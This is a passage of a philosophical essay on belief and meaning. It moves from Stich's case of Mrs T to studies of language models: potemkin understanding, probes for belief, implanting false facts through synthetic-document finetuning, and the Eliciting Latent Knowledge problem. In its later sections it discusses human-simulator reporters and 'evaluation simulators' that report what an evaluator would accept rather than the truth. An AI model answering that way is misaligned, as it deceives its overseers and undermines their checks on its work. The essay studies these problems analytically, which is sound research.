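Burge's patient was wrong about one feature of arthritis but right about many others. Stephen Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes a woman who still affirmed a sentence after losing almost all the beliefs related to it.

Mrs T worked for Stich's family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she often explained how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot where she had left her knitting, then how the Senate differed from the House, and eventually who George Washington was. A few weeks before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was alive or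 dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was. When asked again what had happened to McKinley, she repeated that he was assassinated.

Nearly everyone Stich asked thought that by then Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated, yet she accepted the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" as readily as ever. An interpreter who asked her only what had happened to McKinley could not have distinguished her from someone who knew the history.

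### What her sentence had lost

Stich used the case of Mrs T against the view that a state counts as a particular belief because of what it would produce in combination with other states. He pictured beliefs as sentences on a small screen in the head. If "All men are mortal" and "Socrates was a man" are both on the screen, they produce "Socrates was mortal". Otto has never heard of Socrates, so his "All men are mortal" has never produced that conclusion, but it would if someone added "Socrates was a man". That seems enough for Otto to believe that all men are mortal.

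Suppose Mrs T's illness erased almost everything on her screen except "McKinley was assassinated". If someone put the other sentences back, she would again conclude from this one that McKinley was dead. By the standard that works for Otto, she therefore believed to the end that McKinley was assassinated. Anyone who thinks this is wrong has a reason to accept holism, on which the content of a belief depends on its links to many other beliefs that the person actually has, not just ones she could have.

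Someone can know little about a person and still have beliefs about them, though. Lucy's only belief about Peano was false, but she could still make a claim about him. She did know what a mathematician was and what it is to prove something. If Mrs T had forgotten only who McKinley was, we would be less inclined to say she had lost her belief about him.

Behaviour may not reveal which beliefs are part of a word's meaning, as with Quine's fly. This could make it hard to list the beliefs that nobody can do without, such as the belief that assassinated people are dead. Stich thought there was no natural place to draw a line. His eight-year-old son would say that E = mc², and Stich was strongly inclined to think the boy's belief was radically different from a physicist's. Learning physics would bring the two beliefs closer together, without any moment at which they became the same.

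### Similar enough for the purpose

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of the same book, Stich proposes that what we call sameness of content is really similarity. When a speaker reports that Mrs T believes McKinley was assassinated, the speaker acts out a sincere assertion of "McKinley was assassinated" and claims that Mrs T is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to assert it.

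Two beliefs can be similar in what would cause them and what they would lead to, in the other beliefs their holders have, or in what the holders' words refer to. The context determines which of these similarities matters most. The Soviet Union is more like Canada than Cuba when we are discussing climate, but more like Cuba when we are discussing politics. Stich thought our judgments about what someone believes shift with context in the same way.

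| Believer and sentence | When we say yes | When we hesitate or say no |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs T: "McKinley was assassinated" | She uses it to choose the button that will stop her husband's electric shocks | She can't tell us whether McKinley is dead |
| Alice, a child: "E = mc²" | Quiz producers want a question she can't answer | She has to solve a problem with the equation |
| Fido, a dog: "The squirrel is up the oak" | We are explaining why he barks at the tree | Someone asks whether he knows that squirrels are animals |

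In the imagined button experiment, Mrs T learns that she must press the red button if McKinley was assassinated and the green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Stich found it almost impossible not to explain this by saying she believes McKinley was assassinated.

But the instruction contains the very sentence she still accepts, so she could choose correctly by matching the words. Stich also imagines Paul, who somehow acquires a single sentence of a future science, "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." Paul could pass a button test with that sentence, though Stich says that his isolated state hardly counts as a belief. The test shows which sentence someone accepts, but to find out what the sentence means to Mrs T, we would have to see her do something that depends on McKinley's being dead.

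Reports of belief can rely on similarity and still be precise. An expert who compares a Rembrandt with a forgery under a microscope can say exactly how similar they are. Hewson disputes a different part of Stich's account, the weight it gives to what words refer to outside the believer. She found evidence that the everyday concept of belief is narrow, meaning that it doesn't depend on such reference. Mrs T's case doesn't depend on reference either, because the beliefs she was missing would all have been inside her head.

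Without an appeal to similarity, holism would imply that no two people have the same belief. Ruth and her visitor couldn't even share the belief that it is raining, because they disagree about which meal is called "dinner". They couldn't contradict each other either, because the visitor would never deny exactly what Ruth asserted. Stich can say that their beliefs about the rain are similar enough for anyone's purposes.

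However, to compare the beliefs surrounding two people's sentences, we have to know which of one person's beliefs corresponds to which of the other's, and that requires comparing the contents of those beliefs too. Fodor and Lepore raised much the same difficulty for Churchland's similarity spaces. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues that narrow content fixed by a state's role is either destructively holistic or impossible to compare between people. He thinks Stich's preferred theory of mind, which does without content, has the same problems. An interpreter can start with sentences about what both people can see, as Quine's linguist did, but must then assume that similar causes give those sentences similar contents.

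Stich wouldn't have said exactly what Mrs T believed at the end. He thought nobody had defined "the content" of a belief, and that ascribing content is only describing a belief in a certain way. We define content by truth conditions here, so we can accept much of his account of when a belief report sounds right and still ask when her sentence would be true. Her community's use of "assassinated" gives one answer, but that may be the content of her words and not of any belief she still had.

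### Exams made for people

An interpreter can't check every belief that surrounds a sentence. Teachers have the same problem and manage by asking a few well-chosen questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this works for people but may fail for language models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant string of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and the set of interpretations a human might have is F_h. A keystone is a smallest set of strings S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*. A person who labels the keystone correctly therefore understands the concept.

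Suppose a haiku is any poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and people misunderstand this only in the two ways shown in the middle rows.

| Interpretation | A 5-8-5 poem about snow | A 5-7-5 poem about snow | A 5-7-5 poem about tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expects 5-8-5 | Yes | No | No |
| Accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expects 5-7-5 but rejects poems about tax | No | Yes | No |

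For people, the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only someone with the correct interpretation rejects it. A system with the interpretation in the last row also rejects it, and accepts the 5-7-5 poem about snow. The system will pass until someone asks about tax, and an examiner who has only taught people has no reason to ask.

Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding if it gets a keystone right but has the wrong interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations people might have, and F_l is the set a model might have. Human tests are valid for models when F_l = F_h. It would also be enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h, since a model that could misunderstand a concept only in some of the ways people do would still fail the test if it misunderstood. Either condition is a version of Grandy's principle of humanity, because the examiner has to assume that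 models go wrong in the ways people do.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to supply a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It then agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how common this is using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept. They also asked the models to judge whether examples fitted it, produce examples that met set conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The examples came from sources such as recent poetry competitions, economics doctoral students and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

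The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model's definition was correct, it still got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. The reported failure rate for judging examples is 55%, scaled so that random guessing scores 100%. Guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so a score of 55% means the models were wrong about 28% of the time.

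A definition alone may be a poor test of understanding. We might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried counting a concept only if the model had both defined it and classified several examples correctly. The model did only modestly better on further examples.

The tasks might also be hard for people who know the definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that nobody who understood the concept would make some of the models' mistakes. This is convincing for the missing rhyme, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. A better test would compare the models' failure rate with that of people who had also defined the concept correctly.

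Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that failing a task doesn't always reveal a lack of competence, because something unrelated to the ability may cause the failure. Rhymes and syllables are a likely case. A language model receives fragments of written text, not sounds, so it might have the concept of a rhyme and still be bad at finding one, as a person deaf from birth might be. The lack of sound can't explain mistakes about strict dominance, which a model can work out from a table of payoffs.

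### A different concept or an unstable one

A model that fails these tests might have a consistent concept that differs from ours, like the companion who uses "yawl" for ketches, or it might have no settled concept. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to tell these apart by asking a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking in a separate query whether the result was an example. A companion who swaps the two boats' names will point to a ketch when asked for a yawl, and will still call it a yawl when asked again later.

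GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 means the model always agreed with itself and 1 is what guessing would produce. They contradicted themselves almost a third of the time, so their errors can't all come from a consistent but different concept. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that incoherence is generally part of the problem. But DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 and Gemini 2.0 only 0.09, although both often failed to apply concepts they had defined. These two models might have stable concepts that differ from ours, or they might make the same mistake when they produce an example as when they judge it.

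Even if a model misuses a term consistently, the interpreter has to choose between two explanations. Suppose a model defines an ABAB poem as one whose alternate lines rhyme, but always offers words that share a first letter. It may have a false belief about which words rhyme, or it may use "rhyme" for what we call alliteration. Its definition can't settle this, because the definition itself uses the word "rhyme".

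In a broader test, models answered multiple-choice exam questions. For each conceptual question a model got right, it wrote five related questions, answered them, sometimes with instructions to be slightly wrong, and then graded the answers. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not agree with its own answer when grading it. The average failure rate was 0.62 on the scale where guessing scores 1, so about 31% of the grades were not as expected.

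Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model might also approve its own mistakes. That assumes every wrong answer or grade comes from misunderstanding the concept rather than from carelessness in following a chain of relatives. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself very little on the earlier test, scoring 0.03, but scored 0.66 on this one. It and DeepSeek-R1 were among the newest models in the study and date from early 2025, so we can't assume these rates hold for the much stronger models released since.

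### Four standards for belief

Suppose researchers find something inside a network that seems to tag sentences as true or false. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when such a tag should count as a belief. They look inside the network because a language model's behaviour gives limited evidence, and because paying for accurate forecasts, which works with people, is unlikely to motivate a model. They propose four standards, which a tag can meet to varying degrees.

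Accuracy requires the tag to be right about most things the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to the principle of charity. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, which is closer to Lewis's version of the principle, but reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs do more to explain a model's success.

But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, where true sentences also tend to be easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes identified over 80% of common facts correctly, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences with "not".

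Coherence requires the tags to be logically consistent and to stay the same when only the wording changes. If a model tags "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also tag "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can apply this standard without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is odd and that it is even. Many properties other than truth also meet this standard, such as being true in some imaginary world.

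Uniformity requires that researchers can read the tag the same way whether a sentence is about cities, numbers or people. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly because it makes the tag useful to interpreters. Use requires the model to rely on the tag when producing output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If it recommends a newspaper instead after researchers alter its tag for "Umbrellas help keep people dry", the change is evidence of use.

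Most of this concerns the model's attitude to a sentence, not the sentence's content. When we ask whether the tag marks truth or popular opinion, we are asking what the model is doing with "Paris is the capital of France", not whether "Paris" refers to Paris. An interpreter can ask whether each standard would reveal that the model's sentences had different contents from ours.

| Standard | Would different contents show up? |
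|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes, if they made the tagged sentences false, but not if the changes cancelled out as in Putnam's argument |
| Coherence | Only if they broke the logical links between sentences or separated sentences that we take to mean the same |
| Uniformity | No, because the same kind of tag could accompany any contents |
| Use | Yes, if altering a tag changed the wrong answers, such as advice about shoes instead of rain |

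Accuracy and use are therefore the strongest tests of content, and both start by reading the model's sentences as ordinary English. By testing use, an interpreter can also check whether a sentence still has its usual consequences, which provides some of what was missing with Mrs T.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a tag could meet the standards without being a belief. Someone packing for a trip may accept that it will rain, and act accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance, like belief, is fairly coherent, covers many subjects and guides action, but unlike belief it changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend watching how a model behaves when researchers vary the stakes and the evidence. The traveller accepts the same thing a pessimist believes, that it will rain, so the objection doesn't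 settle what the model's sentences mean.

### Facts implanted by training

When researchers give a model a new belief, they know what belief they intended and can look for its consequences. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly using a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The claims included that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

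Nobody can change a belief about gravity and leave everything else alone. If the law is different, either the length of the year changes or something else must keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues therefore wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which each claim was true, with supporting reasons and consequences. They compared three ways of getting a model to believe it:

- The prompting method put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most persuasive of 20 versions.
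- Mechanistic editing adjusted the weights that connect a subject with an answer, so that "cake" led to 450°F.
- Synthetic document finetuning trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and the like that agreed with the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They then tested how the claim affected related tasks by asking models to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Both prompted models and those trained on documents usually answered as if the claim were true, except when it was absurd. Mechanistic editing did badly, often conveying one consequence of a claim without the rest, even though the researchers had edited in the background story clause by clause. The edited models are a little like Paul, though he received only one sentence.

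Some of this spread may be recall, since the background stories already included likely consequences. The oven code is better evidence because writing software is very different from continuing a textbook.

Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models, either by telling them that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having Claude argue with them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false claim. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, again except for the most absurd claims, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude that it was true. Telling a reasoning model to think for longer made almost no difference.

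Probes generally classified the implanted statements as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe could still pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that this needn't mean the model disbelieved them, because the probe may have detected the unusual style of the invented documents.

The tests on related tasks also give evidence about what the model believes. Training a model to accept "Cakes bake at 450°F" might have changed its belief about cakes or made "450°F" its name for the temperature we call 350°F. The oven code would contain 450 in either case. But a model that had only renamed the temperature would have no reason to expect ovens to wear out sooner. If it had shifted all its names for temperatures by a hundred degrees, it would say that water boils at 312°F. Answers about wear and boiling water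 can therefore distinguish a new belief from a new use of words. Another language model graded the answers, reading them as ordinary English, so it would have missed a change of meaning that affected all of them consistently.

A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model might accept the law for the sake of an exercise, as Friedman and Duede's objection would allow, or it might have separate beliefs that different questions bring out. The meaning of the sentence is less doubtful, because a model that works out that doubling the distance cuts the pull of gravity to an eighth, instead of a quarter, is using "inverse cube" as we do. Mrs T clearly accepted her sentence, but it was doubtful what it still meant to her.

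## A question-answering system trained on correct feedback

Slocum and colleagues deliberately gave their models false beliefs. Developers more often want a system to tell them something true that they don't already know and can't check. One way to train such a system is to ask it questions whose answers they can check and reward correct ones. They then have to hope that it will report what it believes when nobody can check its answers.

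Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the problem its name and explained why this method may fail. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, which works on making powerful AI systems safe.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far from a camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera would show after those actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would judge to be good. Many of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. A series that stops a thief and one that replaces the diamond with a fake could both lead to the same reassuring video.

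If the predictor uses the presence of a fake to predict that the camera will show a diamond, it presumably also represents the fact that the real one is gone. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter", an addition to the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple episodes in which people can tell what happened.

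"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator answers by translating the predictor's model of the situation into the terms people use. The human simulator answers by working out what a person would conclude from the video.

| What the camera shows | What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | The diamond is safe | "Yes" | "Yes" |
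| An empty pedestal | A thief took it | "No" | "No" |
| A diamond | A thief left a fake | "No" | "Yes" |

Training would include episodes like the first two but not the third, because people would label the third wrongly. The two reporters would therefore get the same score, and Christiano and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious which one training would produce. If people mislabelled some of the training episodes, the simulator would score higher, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

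More varied training data would help up to a point. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. Someone operating the vault thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates this observer will get the episode wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses will get it right, but will still miss a trick that no person could have thought of.

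The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another remedy. The direct translator gives different answers in situations that look the same on camera, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. However, a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

### Truth and honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It represents an environment as a diagram of variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Some variables describe the world, one is the agent's answer, and one is the score the agent receives for it.

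A variable is observable for people with direct access to it and latent for everyone else. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in 1846. The variables that matter here are latent for the people asking the questions, so they can't base the agent's score directly on those variables.

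The true model of the environment, M\*, gives its actual causes and probabilities. The agent has its own model, M^A, which may be wrong. A question names a variable Y, and the agent answers with one of Y's possible values. The answer y is truthful if Y really has that value. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to M^A, given what the agent observes, o:

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

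The definition concerns the agent's best guess, not how sure it is, so an agent that is only 51% confident that some code works is honest if it answers "correct".

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between truth and honesty with two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so he occasionally makes an honest mistake. The other has linesmen who are never wrong, but he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them. When he overrules them, he gets the decision wrong, but he is also being honest.

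An agent makes neither kind of mistake if it is capable enough and observes enough to settle the answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that such an agent is honest exactly when it is truthful. Their proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that an agent needs a nearly accurate model of its environment to do nearly as well as possible under every change to that environment. The equivalence between honesty and truthfulness holds in almost all environments where the best decision depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects only its score. If developers could always reward such an agent for true answers, they would also be rewarding it for honest ones.

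### Two systems that check code

In another of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. The numbers here are invented. The engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code, all correctly. The agent then receives 1,000 new pieces, including 200 with subtle faults that she would miss.

| Code | Number of pieces | System that answers the question | System that predicts the engineer's verdict |
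|---|---|---|---|
| Training, working | 600 | "Correct" | "Correct" |
| Training, obvious faults | 400 | "Faulty" | "Faulty" |
| New, working | 500 | "Correct" | "Correct" |
| New, obvious faults | 300 | "Faulty" | "Faulty" |
| New, subtle faults | 200 | "Faulty" | "Correct" |

Both systems score 1,000 in training. On the new code, the system that answers the question is right every time, and the system that predicts the engineer's verdict gets 200 pieces wrong. If the engineer marked the new answers herself, she would give full marks to the system that predicts her verdict and 800 to the system that answers the question.

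Friedl and colleagues call a system that predicts the verdict an evaluation simulator, since the feedback needn't come from a person. An evaluation simulator may understand the code very well. If the code has a subtle fault, the simulator might have a credence of 0.03 that it works and 0.95 that the engineer will pass it. The simulator bases its answer on the 0.95, although an honest answer would depend on the 0.03.

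Now suppose the engineer labelled ten of the training pieces "correct" even though they had subtle faults. The system that answers the question would score 990, and the simulator would still score 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that does as well as possible is an evaluation simulator.

Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer pressed the wrong button for one piece in a hundred at random, the agent couldn't tell which ones, so its best guess for each piece would still be the true label. The theorem applies only to agents that do as well as possible. An actual training run might stop at the honest system with 990, but the developers would have no guarantee of that.

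The second theorem covers an engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The same answers achieve both goals throughout training, so an evaluation simulator, which pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere, does as well as possible in training.

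### How much the theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues call a method "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. If we assume the method is indifferent between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator, it follows almost immediately that it may produce the simulator. Beyond this, the proof shows that perfect feedback in training doesn't rule the simulator out.

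In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more generally that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But such a method may still favour one of two solutions that score the same, because the usual training procedure adjusts a network's weights in many small steps and might reliably reach one before the other. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that translating what the predictor has already worked out would be the most natural way to answer. If developers had good evidence that training favours honest systems in this way, the theorem wouldn't apply to them. They might also break the tie by rewarding a system according to its internal activity, if anyone could read beliefs from it.

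The theorem also doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the simulator. A method that produced it in one of every million training runs would still fail to give certainty. That rate might be good enough for a program that checks homework, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, because they feared that one tested only on weaker systems would fail on more capable ones.

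### What "correct" means to the system

Friedl and colleagues assume that M\* and M^A contain the same variables, and that each question refers to one of these variables in a language the agent shares with its developers. In their mathematics, every variable has a unique name and a question gives one of those names, so the agent can't misunderstand it. They list both assumptions as limitations. They also ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model.

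That would be an extreme case of ontology mismatch, in which a system divides the world into different variables or categories than its interpreter does. Some mismatches are easy to handle. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The reporter can find the points the diamond occupies and check which of the person's categories they fall under.

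What the reporter should say is less clear if a thief swaps the diamond's atoms for other carbon atoms, one by one, over many years. The predictor could track every atom, and people might still disagree about whether the original diamond was in the vault. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside. They admit they can't say precisely what the translation from the predictor's variables to a person's should be, or why we should expect one to exist. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, calls learning to map between the two models the core difficulty, and *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists severe mismatches among the conditions that make the problem especially hard.

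A much smaller mismatch would be enough to mislead the engineer. Suppose the agent's model, like M\*, has one variable for whether the code works and another for whether she would pass it, but the agent uses "correct" to mean that she would pass it. It could then call subtly faulty code "correct" and be reporting exactly what it believes. This third reading of the system's behavior becomes possible once we drop the assumption of a shared language. It is an inference from the paper, not one of its theorems.

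All three systems in this table have a credence of 0.03 that the code works and 0.95 that the engineer would pass it.

| System | What it means by "correct" | How strongly it accepts "This code is correct" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with the ordinary meaning | The code works | 0.03 | "Faulty" |
| Evaluation simulator | The code works | 0.03 | "Correct" |
| Honest, with another meaning | The engineer would pass it | 0.95 | "Correct" |

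In the formula h(s) = b(c(s)), all three systems have the same b. An interpreter who takes the simulator at its word is wrong about h, because the simulator outputs a sentence it doesn't accept. If she takes the last system at its word, she is right about h but wrong about c. The simulator and the last system give the same answers to "Is this code correct?", in training and afterwards. Whether the last system is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition depends on which variable we take the question to name, and the definition doesn't determine that.

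The engineer can learn more by asking what a function does with a particular input. Suppose the function crashes when given an empty list, but she would expect it to return 0. She asks what it does with an empty list. The simulator predicts her opinion and answers "It returns 0". If the last system uses only the word "correct" in an unusual way, it will answer "It crashes", and she can run the function to see which answer is right. But it might use every sentence in this way, so that "It returns 0" means that she would say it returns 0. Its answers would then match the simulator's on every question. An interpretationist who considers only these answers has no basis for calling one system honest and the other dishonest.

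Christiano and colleagues propose that a model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms. The system with the unusual meaning could meet this condition. It could predict that the engineer would say, "Code with a fault I missed isn't correct." That would show that it knows how she uses the word, but not that it uses the word the same way. Ruth's visitor can likewise know that northerners call their noon meal "dinner" and still use the word for his own evening meal.

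If the system learned English from ordinary text before this training, an externalist will say that its "correct" means what programmers mean by it. On that view, the system resembles Burge's patient, because it sincerely gives a false answer when it misunderstands a word it shares with everyone else. The developers would need to correct that misunderstanding, whereas an evaluation simulator already understands the question and needs a different goal.

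### Predicting an agent from its decisions

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much an interpreter can learn from an agent's decisions and their results if the two agree on the variables. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the best expected result in its own causal model, and that this model is right about what each decision does in the training environment. The second assumption, called grounding, is a demanding version of charity because it makes the agent right about everything the interpreter has observed in that environment.

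In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Two patients in five have blood pressure at a particular level, and the agent knows exactly how often each treatment works for patients at that level and for everyone else. Doctors now consider using the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which brings the blood pressure of everyone who takes it to that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything the agent has seen so far but make different predictions about these new patients.

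| Patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, on both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on the other model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model will keep preferring treatment 1, and an agent with the other will switch to treatment 0. An agent's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has. The models resemble Williams's "bubble" interpretations, which agree about everything Sally will ever encounter and differ beyond it. Here, however, doctors could test the difference by giving the drug to a few patients and seeing which treatment the agent chooses.

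The observations narrow the possibilities. Treatment 1 works for all of the 40% of patients already at the right level, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that level. With the drug, treatment 1 could therefore work for 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The agent may expect treatment 1 to do up to 80 percentage points better than treatment 0, or up to 40 points worse.

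If nine patients in ten were already at that level, only one in ten would be unknown and the ranges would be much narrower. Bellot and colleagues prove that for changes like this one, an interpreter can rule out a decision exactly when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other decision. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges further. But if the interpreter and the agent know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the interpreter can't rule out any decision from past behaviour.

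Even if nothing changes, the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal all of its beliefs. On one account of fairness, a decision is fair to a patient if she would have done equally well after it as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the agent believing its decisions are fair in this sense, and that no behaviour is enough to show that it believes they are even close to fair.

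The agent may also have a goal other than what the doctors measure. Suppose it has its own idea of health, which usually agrees with the doctors' biomarker. If the interpreter knows nothing about how closely the two agree, she can't rule out any decision after the change. If at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the biomarker are also healthy by the agent's standard, treatment 1 can look at most 64 points worse to the agent, compared with 40 when the agent and the doctors have the same goal.

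Friedl and colleagues say that this analysis covers only substitute goals that stay correlated with the intended one when the environment changes. But Bellot and colleagues say they don't need to know how the two goals are related after the change, because their ranges already allow for that uncertainty. On either account, it is hard to learn much from a good training record. The engineer's verdict agreed with the truth on all 1,000 training pieces, the best record any substitute for the truth could have, but none of those pieces had a subtle fault.

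## An Othello-playing network read from the inside

In the medical example, the agent's past decisions didn't reveal which causal model it had. If the agent were a neural network, an engineer could also examine its activations. The board game Othello is a good test of how much this helps, because the engineer can work out where every disc is and compare that with the network's activations.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and black goes first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Anyone who follows a game from a written list of moves must track these changes to know which moves are legal.

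In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million computer-generated games. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for every square except the four that hold discs at the start. The researchers didn't give the network the rules or tell it which squares were next to each other. On new games, its first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

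The network could not have learned to make legal moves by memorizing games. When Li and colleagues removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the error rate was still only 0.02%. But legal moves don't show whether the network keeps track of the board or finds them in some other way.

### Probing the squares and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The researchers knew the right answers because they could replay the games.

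The researchers first tried linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. These were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at Othello-GPT's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on the random network, so its success depended on something Othello-GPT had learned and not just on the probe's own ability to compute the board.

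To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They repeated the adjustment in several layers, because a later layer could restore the original disc. Then they checked whether the network's moves were legal on the altered board. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight choices and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

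In 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have learned the right moves for these positions by seeing them in training. Li and colleagues had given it something like a false belief about one disc, and its moves fit that belief.

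### "Black" or "mine"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with probes that instead classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not to Othello-GPT, which predicts both players' moves.

| Type of probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
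|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With an extra layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A small calculation shows why changing the labels can matter so much. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, m and p. m is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, while p is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

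| Turn | Disc | m | p | m × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | 1 |

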